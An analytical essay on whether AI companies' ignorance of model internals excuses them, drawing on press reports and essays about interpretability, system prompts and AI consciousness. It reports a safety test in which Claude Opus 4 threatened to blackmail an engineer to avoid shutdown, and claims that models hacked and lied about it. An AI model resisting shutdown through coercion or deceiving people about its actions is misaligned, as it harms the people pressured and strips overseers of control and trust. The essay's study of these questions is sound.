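Testing, limits and independent checks can make a system trustworthy for a particular use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the AI companies argue people don't need to fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. That is true of many technologies, but each company still has to show that its own tests and limits are good enough.

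### Who is responsible

The investor Roger McNamee wants to hold AI executives responsible for the hacking. He argues, according to the Los Angeles Times, that software "does exactly what its programming dictates" and that the models were programmed to hack and to lie about it. If "programming" includes the weights, the first claim is the determination premise, which doesn't show what anyone intended. If it means only what people wrote, the second claim is about OpenAI's decisions and needs evidence about them.

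*The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press, argues that companies know many things about their models, and that these are obscured by the opposite argument, that nobody is to blame because nobody knows how the models work. Companies know what text they trained a model on and how they selected it. They also know the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message, and any changes they make to users' text before the model gets it. A company could publish these design decisions without understanding any of the model's neurons. For example, Salvaggio says that when Elon Musk's company launched its chatbot Grok, the chatbot's distinctive character came from a line in the system prompt telling it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

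Salvaggio's main example is a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. In 84% of the runs, it threatened to blackmail him. Axios reported that Anthropic didn't know why. Salvaggio answers that the testers had set up a drama with only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and that the model continued the story.

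He is right that the testers' choices belong in any account of the result. But "it followed statistical patterns shaped by the prompt" would equally well have explained a model that accepted the shutdown, so it doesn't explain why blackmail was so much more common. Anthropic can know exactly what was in the prompt without knowing the reason for that difference.

A company can be fully informed about its own decisions even if it doesn't understand its model's weights, and that ignorance doesn't excuse the decisions. Responsibility doesn't normally depend on a complete explanation. A court can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite without hearing any evidence about the dog's neurons, if the owner knew that the dog was dangerous and let it run loose.

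Admitting ignorance can also be a reason for more scrutiny. Axios treats it that way and complains that neither the government nor the public seems likely to demand any. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* predicts that people would be more worried about AI, and more open to regulating it, if they knew how little its makers understand it. Amodei's essay on interpretability cites the same ignorance as a reason for more research.

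Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has suggested that some companies calling for a slowdown really want relief from existing laws. Huang sells chips to these companies and has his own reasons to oppose a slowdown. But it would still be useful for regulators to ask whether a company that says it doesn't understand its product is offering to accept more duties or asking for fewer.

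### From "not understood" to "alive"

Some people make the opposite mistake and conclude that neural networks can't be understood because we don't understand them now. Axios, for example, begins with the fact that companies don't know exactly why their models work, and a few paragraphs later describes a technology "with capabilities beyond human understanding".

*Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* compares looking at a network to looking at an encrypted calculation without the key. The comparison is too pessimistic, because cryptographers design encryption to be unreadable, while nobody designs training to hide anything. Researchers have already found the waves that one network uses to add numbers, and the features for rhyming words in Claude.

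Biological language can also mislead. Futurism reports that researchers now study AI models like biological systems, and quotes Josh Batson of Anthropic calling the work "very much a biological type of analysis". Batson is describing a research method, but a reader could easily think he means that the models are something like organisms.

Being hard to predict isn't a sign of life either. Nobody can predict the output of SHA-256 without running it, or the paths of three black holes far into the future.

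A chatbot's remarks about its own inner life are also weak evidence that it has one. Metz reports that AI agents have been emailing philosophers to discuss their consciousness. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, points out that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that encourages it to explore such questions, so treating the results as a discovery is circular. Grzankowski and colleagues, who are more willing than Suleyman to say that models have beliefs, agree that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why models produce similar descriptions.

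But Suleyman also calls current systems "internally hollow", and pointing out a circular argument doesn't show that they are. wmbriggs, in *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, argues that a computer whose clock ticked once a day would do everything a fast one does, yet nobody would think it was alive. This shows that speed alone isn't a sign of life, but not that switches can't support a mind, since a brain slowed to one signal a day wouldn't look alive either. Both writers may be right about today's models, but they need evidence about consciousness as well as a description of the hardware.

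The determination premise does rule out one kind of mystery, that some hidden ingredient helps produce the output. Researchers with the weights can also repeat a strange answer exactly, change one number and see what difference it makes, whereas neuroscientists can't return a living brain to an earlier state and try again. Researchers studying neural networks therefore have unusually good conditions for seeking an explanation, though they may not find one short enough to understand.

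The claim that AI systems are "beyond control" also needs separate evidence. People control many things they don't understand, and they understand some things, such as earthquakes, much better than they can control them. Whether engineers can stop a particular AI system depends on what it can access, who is monitoring it, and whether the limits on it work.
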